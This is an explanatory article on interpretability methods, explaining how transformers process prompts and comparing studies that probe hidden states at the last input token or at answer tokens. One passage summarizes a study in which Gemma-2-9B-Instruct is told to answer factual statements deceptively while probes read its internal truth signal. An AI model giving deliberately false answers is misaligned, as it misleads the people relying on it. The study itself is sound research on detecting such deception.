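# Reading a language model's reasoning at the last input token

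## How a language model reads a prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, share a design called the transformer. Given the text "What is the sum of 3 and 4?", a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats the procedure on the longer text. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the intermediate numbers to work out how a model arrives at what it writes. They can't study all of these numbers at once, so they have to choose where in the text to read them. They often choose the end of the prompt, reasoning that the model has gathered the contents of the question by then.

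### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has its own way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose a model splits the example question into nine tokens: *What*, *is*, *the*, *sum*, *of*, *3*, *and*, *4* and the question mark. Rarer words take more tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching interpretability methods to non-experts. Large numbers can also be split, so Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) mostly used whole numbers up to 300 in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*.

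The model first looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, then updates these lists in a fixed series of steps called layers. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In this model, a nine-token prompt produces 288 hidden states, or about 1.2 million numbers.

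Each layer computes two things for a token. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the token's state without looking at any other token. The layer adds both results to the state that was already there. With h(t, l) for the hidden state of token t after layer l:

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard design, in which the attention term is computed first and the MLP works on the sum of that term and the old state. GPT-J, the older model in which Stolfo and colleagues traced arithmetic, computes the two terms in parallel, so its MLP works on h(t, l−1) directly. Both descriptions leave out a rescaling step that does not affect the argument. Because every layer only adds to the state, the state at the top layer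 equals the token's starting list plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps. Information that layer 5 writes at a position can stay there until layer 25 uses it, or it may never be used.

The attention term is a weighted average. For token t, the layer computes a query vector from t's state and compares it with a key vector computed from the state of each token j that t can attend to. The better the match, the larger the weight, and the weights add up to one. The layer then multiplies a value vector from each token j by that token's weight and sums the results. Every layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. One head might put most of the question mark's weight on *3* and *4*, and so copy information about both numbers into the question mark's state.

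### Attention runs only backwards

When a layer updates the token *3*, it can use information from *What*, *is*, *the*, *sum*, *of* and *3* itself, but not from *and*, *4* or the question mark. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the attention sum for a position i over positions j ≤ i only. The restriction exists because a model is trained to predict each next token in a huge body of text, and this training would be pointless if the model had access to the token it had to predict.

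The state at *3* is therefore identical in "What is the sum of 3 and 4?" and "What is the sum of 3 and 90?", so no method of reading that state could recover the second number. The state at *4* can hold information about both numbers and the operation, but not about the punctuation that follows. Only the state at the question mark can hold information about all nine tokens, so Kulumba and colleagues treat the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. The last position has only a slight advantage over *4* in this short prompt, but it has a larger advantage over earlier positions when a long passage comes before the instruction.

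The architecture gives each position access to earlier tokens, but does not guarantee that information from them will reach it. Information about *3* can reach the question mark in one step, or it can pass into the state at *4* in an early layer and from there to the question mark in a later one. If no attention head gives it appreciable weight, it may not arrive at all.

### From the last input token to the first output token

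At the top layer, the model multiplies a token's hidden state by a large matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. This step works at every position in the prompt. For instance, the state at *of* yields a prediction of what follows "What is the sum of". To answer the question, the model needs only the prediction at the last position. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with thirteen philosophy graduate students, participants were confused to learn that the model makes predictions all along the prompt.

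If *7* gets the highest probability, the model appends it as a tenth token and runs again. The state at position ten then yields the next token, perhaps a full stop. The hidden states at the first nine positions don't change, because they can't depend on the tenth. A researcher can therefore run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass and obtain the states the model had while writing the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this property to collect states from just before the first generated token to the end of the model's written reasoning.

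Input and output form a single sequence of positions, with the first generated token immediately after the last prompt token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which follows hidden states through whole answers, numbers them in this order, with state 0 taken from the last prompt token and states 1 to T from the generated tokens.

The state at the last input token already contains the start of the reply, and how much of the answer this includes depends on the wording. If the model replies "7", it predicts *7* from its state at the question mark, the last input token, so the top-layer state there has to single out *7*. The model uses its state at the output token *7* to predict whatever comes next. If it replies "The sum is 7", the top-layer state at the question mark only has to single out *The*, and the model predicts *7* from its state at *is*, three positions later. The state at the question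 mark may still hold the result, but the first word of the reply doesn't show that it does.

### Four tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. Researchers first used probes mainly for linguistic properties, a use Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), but they can train one to predict any property that has labels. For example, one could collect the question mark's state from thousands of sums and train a probe to predict whether the result is even. The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply the state by learned weights and add a constant. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how similar two numbers are, using 9,500 pairs, and trained two linear probes on the state at the prompt's last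 token, a colon. One probe predicted how far apart the numbers are in value, the other how many digits separate them as strings, and the states reflected both. High accuracy is evidence that the state contains the information in a form the probe can extract. But a powerful probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. Low accuracy is little evidence that the information is missing, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

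The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a middle-layer state, with no training required. This gives the words the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that it gives interpretable results for every token of a prompt and at every layer, in five model families including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks *France* first and *Paris* third for the layer-20 state at the word *Tower*. These readings are approximate, because later layers can overwrite a word that leads at layer 10, and information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The tuned lens, described in *What do your logits know?* (2026), adds a learned correction for each layer and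 gives better-calibrated predictions. The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, instead estimates which words a state will make more likely in the model's output, at its own position and at later ones. According to Barez and colleagues, it works best in the middle of the network, roughly from 38% to 92% of the way up in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Activation patching changes part of the model's computation and measures the effect on its answer. In the procedure of Stolfo and colleagues, a researcher would run "What is the sum of 3 and 4?" and store what one component, say the attention step of layer 13, writes at the last token. The researcher would then run "What is the sum of 2 and 6?" twice, once unchanged and once with the stored value in place of the component's own. If the patch lowers the probability of *8* and raises that of *7*, the component carries information that the model uses for its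 answer. Stolfo and colleagues did this for every attention and MLP step at every position, and found the largest effects at the number tokens in the first layer and at the last token in the middle and later layers. Researchers often score a patch as a percentage, where 0 means that it changed nothing and 100 means that it fully restored the answer of the run the stored value came from. The results can mislead because other components sometimes compensate for the change, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, and because replacing a value with zeros or noise can push the network into states that never occur in normal use.

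Cosine similarity compares two hidden states. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, gave a model the same question in several languages and averaged the similarity over all pairs of languages and all layers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the measure to the model's written reasoning, comparing the state at the end of a truncated passage with its English counterpart. A high value shows that two states are alike, but not in what respect. The measure also needs a baseline because even unrelated states tend to point in similar directions in late layers, and Kulumba and colleagues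 warn that this inflates the raw figures.

### Information present and information used

Probes, the logit lens and cosine similarity can show that information is present in a state without changing the model's computation. To show that the model uses that information, a researcher has to intervene by patching the state or removing something from it.

The information a probe can read from a model's state can differ widely from the information the model uses to answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer True or False deceptively, and read its state at the final prompt token. They took a probe for truth and used a second network to break the state down into thousands of learned directions, called features. Then they ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately,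 by how sensitive the model's True-or-False choice was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own output far more than removing the shared ones did.

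That result comes from one model and one task, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3 14B. The broader category to which a word belongs was often fairly easy to decode, but the directions that encoded it had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both measures. A good probe result is a reason to run an intervention, but it cannot predict the intervention's outcome.

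### The chat template

The example prompt has so far ended with a question mark, but a prompt to a chat model usually doesn't. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software therefore wraps each message in fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. This wrapping is called the chat template. One widespread format derives from OpenAI's, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It puts a marker that opens a turn and the word *user* before the example question. It adds a marker that closes the turn, another that opens a new one, the word *assistant* and a line break after the question. Without this ending, the model might continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

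Hugging Face shows that two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use quite different markers. Some templates don't mark the start of the reply. One of the two Mistral models, for example, begins its answer directly after the marker that ends the user's message, so the final input token is still not the question mark.

In a chat prompt, the last input token is a piece of formatting that is the same for every question, but information about the question can still reach it. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, read this token, the end of the template's opening for the reply, in three chat models. Their prompts came in pairs that repeated a piece of evidence word for word and changed only the claim it was supposed to bear on, so that the correct label differed. A linear probe on the token's state, one layer below the top, labelled both prompts correctly in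 18 to 21 of 49 pairs. For one of the models, they also trained a classifier on the model's scores for the four possible answers, and it labelled both prompts correctly in eight pairs. Because the token is the same in both prompts, attention must have brought in whatever information the probe picked up. Kong and Li leave open whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer.

The phrase "last token" can refer to two different places in a chat prompt. One is the question mark at the end of the user's question. The state at that token can draw on everything the user wrote, but not on the template tokens that follow. The other is the last input token, which ends the formatted prompt a few positions later. The model predicts the first token of its answer from that position.

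## The case for the last input token

Researchers who read the end of the user's question and those who read the end of the formatted prompt rely on much the same argument. Hu and colleagues set it out in an appendix to their 2024 study of reasoning across ten languages. They collected states at the question mark that closes each question and call it the last input token, so they treat the two positions as one.

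### Four reasons for the choice

Hu and colleagues argue that, because the model starts its answer from the last input token, the state there gradually takes in the main information of the question and comes to reflect how the model processes the whole problem. They cite three earlier studies in support, including the arithmetic experiments of Stolfo and colleagues. The claim needs such evidence because attention allows information from the whole question to reach the last token but does not guarantee that it will.

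The argument is strongest when the answer is a single token. Suppose a model must reply to a multiple-choice question with one letter. It writes no tokens before the letter, so all the computation behind the letter takes place at the input positions. Much of that computation may happen at earlier positions, but it can affect the letter only if attention carries the results to the last position.

The last input token also suited the study's purpose. Hu and colleagues wanted to follow the computation that leads to an answer, which they distinguish from measuring how similar sentences in different languages are. A question and its translation mean the same thing, so a good measure of meaning should score them as similar even if the model answers them differently. The state from which the model starts its answer is a better place to look for differences in how it answers.

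They object briefly to output tokens, saying that reading one would make the reasoning hard to interpret. The way a model generates text helps explain why. The model uses its state at an output token to continue the reply, and that state depends on the words it has already written. A French reply and a Japanese reply could therefore produce different states because they are worded differently, even if the model reached the answer in the same way.

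The last input token also makes it practical to compare languages. If a question takes 15 tokens in English and 40 in Hebrew, the tenth token of one version has no natural counterpart in the other. But each version has one last token, and the model uses it for the same purpose in every language. A researcher who reads it gets one vector per layer for each language and can compare these vectors directly.

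These reasons count against different alternatives. Unequal token counts make it hard to compare sentences token by token, but averaging all the states of a question avoids this problem because it also yields one vector per layer. The difficulty of interpreting output tokens is not a reason to prefer the last input token over an earlier one. The case depends mostly on the claim that the last state gathers information from the question and produces the answer, because only that claim favors the last input token over all the alternatives.

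### Ten languages and two kinds of task

Hu and colleagues studied which abilities carry over when a model learns a task in one language and is then given it in another. They divided reasoning into knowledge retrieval, which means recalling facts from training, and knowledge-free reasoning, which means deriving an answer from information in the prompt. The study covered English, German, French, Italian, Russian, Polish, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese.

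The first half of the study measured behaviour. They trained four models further on a task, usually in English, and tested them in the other languages. Their score, the cross-lingual transfer ratio, starts from the share of questions answered correctly in the training language that the model also gets right in the target language, then corrects for guessing:

transfer ratio = (share also correct − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

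For example, suppose a model answers 80 four-option questions correctly in English and 74 of those correctly in French. The share is 0.925 and chance accuracy is 0.25, so the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.9.

They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with supporting facts, to vary how much the model had to recall. One question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the facts include how many children each man had. Transfer was significantly better when the prompt included the facts, and it improved with more facts.

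They also built a dataset that requires no recalled facts. Its arithmetic questions apply an operation to given numbers, such as adding 11 and 645. Its symbolic questions rearrange, repeat, add or delete words in a list. Its logic questions use invented names: if Alex is Aurora Vale and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, then Alex is Omicron Delta. On this dataset, the transfer ratio often exceeded 90% for seven of the nine target languages. Transfer from English to Arabic and Hebrew was much weaker in LLaMA-2, but models with further training in those languages did far better, and the ratio for Hebrew passed 95%. Poor command of the target language seems to explain much of the shortfall.

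In the second half of the study, Hu and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart to this difference, using only LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. They compared knowledge-free reasoning with three sets of factual questions (MKQA, BoolQ and AmbigQA). Most of these questions require recalling only one fact. The researchers averaged their results over 100 questions from each dataset and repeated the measurements after training the model further on individual tasks.

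### Measuring similarity across languages

The first measure is the average cosine similarity between the states for one question in different languages. Let h(n, a) be the state at the last input token after layer n when the question is in language a. With L languages and N layers, the score for the question is:

CS = sum of cos(h(n, a), h(n, b)) over all layers n and all pairs a ≠ b, divided by L × (L − 1) × N

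Ten languages give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, because the formula counts English–French and French–English separately. This doesn't change the average. Over 32 layers, each question gives 2,880 cosine values, and the score is their mean.

The second measure looks inside the MLP. The MLP in LLaMA multiplies a token's state by a matrix and passes the resulting numbers through a fixed function called SiLU. Hu and colleagues treat each number that comes out as the activation of one neuron, and count a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds a threshold. If S(a) is the set of neurons active in language a, the neuron activation overlap for a question is:

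NAO = L × (number of neurons active in every language) / (sum of the sizes of all the sets S(a))

Suppose a question activates 10 neurons in English, 12 in German and 8 in Chinese, and 5 neurons are active in all three. The overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the average number active per language, which is 5 / 10 = 0.5. The overlap reaches 1 only if exactly the same neurons are active in all three languages.

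The overlap measure is strict when there are many languages. A neuron active in nine of the ten adds nothing to the shared count but adds nine to the denominator. One language the model handles badly can therefore lower the score for all ten, and Arabic and Hebrew each made up less than 0.005% of LLaMA-2's training text. But this strictness affects both kinds of task, so it doesn't by itself explain a difference between them.

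Both measures were significantly higher for knowledge-free reasoning than for retrieval. The result for neurons held at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Further training on reasoning tasks raised the similarity on those tasks, while training on retrieval tasks did not significantly raise similarity and sometimes lowered it. The gap was largest in layers 6 to 25. In layers 26 to 32, the two kinds of task had similar values before the extra training, and only the values for reasoning tasks rose notably after it.

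Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model reasons with mostly the same neurons in every language but stores facts in different neurons for different languages. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have only overall scores and haven't identified particular reasoning or knowledge neurons. The evidence is also correlational, since they didn't switch off the shared neurons to see whether reasoning then failed in all ten languages.

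### Could the answer format explain the result?

The appendices suggest another possible explanation for the gap, since the two kinds of task differ in the form of their answers as well as in their need for recall. The table gives the paper's examples, with the text that Hu and colleagues added to make every question end the same way.

| Dataset | Example | Expected answer | Added ending |
|---|---|---|---|
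| Knowledge-free reasoning | Add 11 and 645, then choose from four options | D (656) | "Which option should I choose?" in each language |
| MKQA | Who sings "I Hear You Knocking But You Can't Come In"? | Dave Edmunds | A question mark where one was missing |
| BoolQ | Do Iran and Afghanistan speak the same language? | True | A question mark where one was missing |
| AmbigQA | How often does spermatogenesis occur? | 74 days | None needed |

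The correct answer to a reasoning question is the same letter in all ten languages, whereas an answer such as "Dave Edmunds" would normally be written in different characters, and so different tokens, in Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese. The property that makes the last input token attractive for studying reasoning also makes it sensitive to the form of the reply. If the model is about to write *D* in every language, its states at this token may be similar for that reason alone, even if it reached *D* in ten different ways.

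The closing question could have a similar effect. In every language, the reasoning prompts end by asking which option to choose, so the last state may largely represent that a choice between options comes next. The arithmetic questions also contain numerals, which look much the same in all ten languages. These points are inferred from the templates and examples in the appendices, and they show only that the comparison leaves another explanation possible.

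Open-ended answers are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Hu and colleagues include BoolQ among the retrieval tasks with lower similarity, even though its questions call for True or False rather than names in several scripts. But the words for true and false differ between languages, unlike the letter *D*, and BoolQ questions lack the added sentence about options. BoolQ therefore tests the effect of having few possible answers more than the effect of having the same answers in every language.

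The result for the middle layers is a stronger reply to the objection that identical answer tokens caused the gap. If they did, we would expect the gap to be clearest near the top of the network, where the state must determine the next token. Before the extra training, the top layers gave similar values for both kinds of task. The increase there after training on reasoning fits the answer-format explanation better, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to the model's more consistent outputs across languages.

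However, a model can select its answer well below the top layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) transferred states at the last token between prompts that called for different emotion words. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the transfer had no effect in early layers but usually changed the model's answer from about layer 10 onwards. Layer 25 of 32 in LLaMA-2 is proportionally higher than layer 10 of 16. So the range where Hu and colleagues found the largest gap could include layers that already represent the letter the model is about to output, and the closing question could affect even lower layers.

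The middle-layer result makes the simplest version of the objection unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would give the factual questions four lettered options and the same closing sentence. Comparing different reasoning questions across languages, such as one sum in French and another in Polish, would also help. If their states were almost as similar as those for translations of a single sum, the shared format would explain most of the similarity.

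### Probing for truth and correctness

Many researchers who work in a single language also read the last token. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, a 2025 study of sentiment by Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, describes this as the current standard way to represent a sentence. It traces the practice to work from 2023 on truthfulness, honesty and factual knowledge, including studies by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell. Recent authors' reasons overlap with those of Hu and colleagues but are seldom identical.

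In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. They read the final token because causal attention "ensures this position has aggregated information from the entire input sequence". The architecture can't guarantee this, but their results show that the position often does hold what the probe needs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." were almost perfect from early or middle layers. Probes for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52." became accurate only in much later layers.

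What a probe picked up depended on the layer as well as the position. Probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 scored true negated statements as false and false ones as true. They had apparently learned a feature that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both affirmative and negated statements. Even in later layers, probes carried over poorly to tasks with several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

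For other researchers, the advantage of the last input token is that the model hasn't answered yet. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's state at the end of a question predicts if its answer will be right. They couldn't use an output token because the prediction had to come before the answer. They collected states from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, let each model answer, and marked the answers. They then subtracted the average state for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The resulting direction can be used to score any new question.

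A direction learned from general trivia also worked for questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. Chance is 0.5. They compared their method with asking the model how confident it was and with training a classifier on a separate representation of the question's text. On birth years, their method beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to learn a robust direction.

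The direction did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that correctness on facts and correctness in mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions in the state. It's also possible that the model works out a solution while writing it, so success partly depends on steps it hasn't yet taken at the last input token. The direction did work on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", which is consistent with this second explanation but doesn't establish it.

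A third use of this position is to compare what a model's state contains with what the model answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. They applied a linear probe to the state at the last prompt token and took the model's probabilities for *Yes* and *No* at the same position. Because both measurements come from the same token in the same run, a difference between them can't be due to a difference in the context available at that point.

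On 80 questions whose correct answer contradicted common sense, the probe recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models. The models themselves answered only 35% to 52.5% of the questions correctly. The logit lens, applied to the same layer as the probe, did little better, at 50% to 58.3%. The information was therefore available at the last prompt token, but in a form that the output step did not turn into the right answer. This supports the claim that the token gathers information from the question, but makes it harder to claim that the token's content shows how the model arrives at its reply.

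Ding and Zhang also intervened on the state. Removing the direction that separated questions from their reversed versions nearly erased the difference between the model's predictions for the two, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing a state's value along that direction did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole state had a larger effect. On 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had got wrong, substituting the state from a matching common-sense question raised accuracy from zero to 57.1%. They replaced the state at layer 27 of 28, where little computation remains before the model predicts the next token, so the result is weak evidence about where the model did its causal reasoning.

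Some studies of truthfulness do not rely only on this token. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reads both the last prompt token and the last answer token because earlier studies disagree about which is more informative. The last prompt token can reveal whether the model is likely to make something up, and the last answer token can reveal whether the finished answer is faithful to the source. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token with an average over tokens and chose the average.

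The term "last token" can also be misleading, because it may refer to the last *generated* token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes that token as a common choice in work on false statements by models, because it can draw on everything before it. This argument from attention favours whichever token comes last in the text under study, so it can't by itself justify choosing the last input token over the last generated one.

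*ReLope* (2026), which is about choosing between models for questions that combine text and images, compared token positions and layers and found that the last token's state was the best single state for predicting whether an answer would be correct. But the paper also points out that the model produces this state to generate an answer, and that nothing in its training requires the state to make correctness easy to read. The paper therefore trains a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

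### Probing for sentiment and emotion

Tak and colleagues expected the emotion signal to be strongest at the last token because the model predicts its next word from there. They therefore designed each prompt to describe a situation and lead the model to name the emotion, from 13 options, as its next token. The descriptions came from a collection of 6,800 accounts by people who had reported what they felt. To study the model when it performed the task properly, they kept only the cases where its answer matched the person's own label.

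They tested this expectation in several ways. Probes on the last five tokens of Llama 3.2 1B grew steadily more accurate towards the end of the prompt. In the same model, attention from the last token went mainly to structural parts of the prompt in early layers and first reached emotionally important words in the description in layer 9. Transferring the attention output at the last token from one prompt to another changed the emotion most successfully in layers 9 to 11, while transferring MLP outputs worked best in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention in a few middle layers collects emotional information from the other tokens and adds it to the last token's state, where the MLPs process it further.

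The argument for the last input token requires this sequence, and the patching results show that the information affects the answer. However, the prompts favoured the argument because the answer was one word and came immediately. The experiment also included only cases in which the model and the person agreed, so it shows where successful recognition happens and may be less informative about failures.

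In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) compared the last input token with averages over tokens before choosing the last token for their main experiments. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to identify the emotion in Reddit comments. They then grouped the model's states into clusters, without using emotion labels, and measured how well the clusters matched 28 categories assigned by people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The last token scored 0.171, compared with 0.045 for an average over the comment and 0.042 for an average over the whole prompt. For four broad classes of sentiment, the scores were 0.129, 0.010 and 0.003, in the same order.

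The instruction to identify an emotion contributed to this advantage. When the model received only the comment, the score for the 28 categories was 0.106. Asking for the emotion seems to make the relevant information more prominent in the last state, as one would expect if that state prepares the answer. All the scores are low, and Iyer and colleagues made the comparison in one small model, so they present their choice as a matter of method and don't claim it is best for every model.

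Di Palma and colleagues reached a different result with the same model. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, they trained classifiers to recognise six emotions. The best classifier on the last token was right 68.3% of the time, while one that combined the average, maximum and minimum over all tokens reached 78.8%. The two studies used different texts and different methods. Clustering shows the largest differences between the states, whereas a trained classifier can find emotional information even when larger differences have nothing to do with emotion. The last token can therefore do better in clustering and worse in classification.

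### Probing for linguistic knowledge

Studies of grammar usually give the model a sentence and no instruction. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the original sentences from the altered ones using the model's state at the last token, which is generally a punctuation mark. On standard grammar tests, the probe was more accurate than the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. It was less accurate than those probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that the probe had learned something more specific than how likely a sentence is.

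A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.67 for Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues could apply the same probe across languages without matching up words, because they took one state from the end of each sentence. Hu and colleagues sought the same practical benefit.

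Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, chose the closing punctuation mark mainly because every sentence has a final token. A researcher might prefer to read the state at the word where the error becomes clear, such as *likes* in "These dogs likes to jump." But someone has to mark that word in every sentence, and only 40 of the 67 datasets in BLiMP, a widely used English grammar test, include such marks. Li and Kim subtracted the average state for each punctuation mark so that the probe couldn't rely on which mark it was, and found that states from 25 models separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

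At the full stop in these experiments, the model predicts how the text might continue, not whether the sentence is grammatical, and grammaticality may matter little for that prediction. The argument that the last input token produces the answer therefore doesn't apply. The remaining reasons to read this token are that it can draw on the whole sentence and is easy to find. The probes' success shows that access to the whole sentence can be enough to make grammaticality readable there.

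Another reason to use the last input token is precedent. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, call the final token "a common starting point" in probing and cite earlier work on truthfulness, sentiment and the structure of words. They used it to test what text-only models represent about the sound of words. In one experiment, a probe had to tell whether two words rhyme, excluding the easiest cases, where the last three letters match. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe was right 79.8% of the time at its best layer, against about 50% for a probe trained on random numbers. Liao and Shi did not choose the last token because of any expected link to sound, but it still held information about sound that the spelling doesn't directly give.

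## The case for reading the tokens that state the content

The last token can draw on everything before it, but a model doesn't generally need to copy everything there. Suppose a model has written "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". If the next words depend on the city's name, attention can bring it in directly from *Hartford*, so the states in between don't have to hold it. Whether Hartford is the right answer may also matter little for predicting what comes after *city*. This suggests reading the token where the text states or completes the content instead.

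### Exact answer tokens

The best-known evidence for this rule comes from answers that models write. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They used two Mistral and two Llama 3 models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. Many earlier studies limited the answer to one token or used examples in the prompt to keep it short. Orgad and colleagues let the models reply freely, so the answer could come anywhere in the reply.

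They define exact answer tokens as those whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards. In the example, replacing *Hartford* does this, but replacing *iconic* does not. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they found these tokens with simple rules. For open questions, a program searched the reply for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the question and the reply and asked it to extract the short answer, trying up to five times. They dropped any question for which this failed. In a separate check on 1,000 trivia questions, each model successfully extracted the answers from its own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

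Orgad and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each token position and layer. The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end of the reply, but not as high. Middle and later layers usually gave the best results. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer for each position. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Winobias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, and Math contains arithmetic word problems.

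| Model and dataset | Last input token | Last exact answer token | Last generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

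The last exact answer token scored higher than the last input token in 39 of the 40 pairings of four models with ten datasets. The exception was the base version of Mistral-7B on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the last input token scored 0.88 and the last exact answer token scored 0.84.

This comparison partly reflects what information is available at each token. The state at the last input token can't depend on an answer that the model hasn't written yet, which is why Orgad and colleagues call this position "inherently inaccurate" for detecting errors. For example, when asked 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the wrong answer, Caerleon, 29 times and the right one, Blaenavon, once. The state at the last input token was the same every time, so a probe there would give all 30 answers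 the same score. A probe at the exact answer token can score each answer separately. When Orgad and colleagues used such a probe to choose among 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including some that the model usually got wrong.

The comparison with the last generated token is a better test of the rival rule, because both positions come after the answer. The exact answer token scored higher in 38 of 40 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. So the signal of correctness can be clear at the answer and much weaker a sentence later. In 12 cases, the last generated token scored below the last input token.

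The method for locating the answer could have affected some of these scores. On open questions, a text search located the right answers and a language model located most of the wrong ones, so the chosen tokens might differ in ways that help a probe. But the advantage was just as clear on Winobias, which has only two candidate answers, so simple rules could locate both right and wrong ones.

The advantage extends to methods without a trained probe. A common measure of confidence takes the lowest score the model gave to any token it wrote. Restricting this measure to the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC on Math from 0.51 to 0.71 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but made the measure slightly worse on Winobias.

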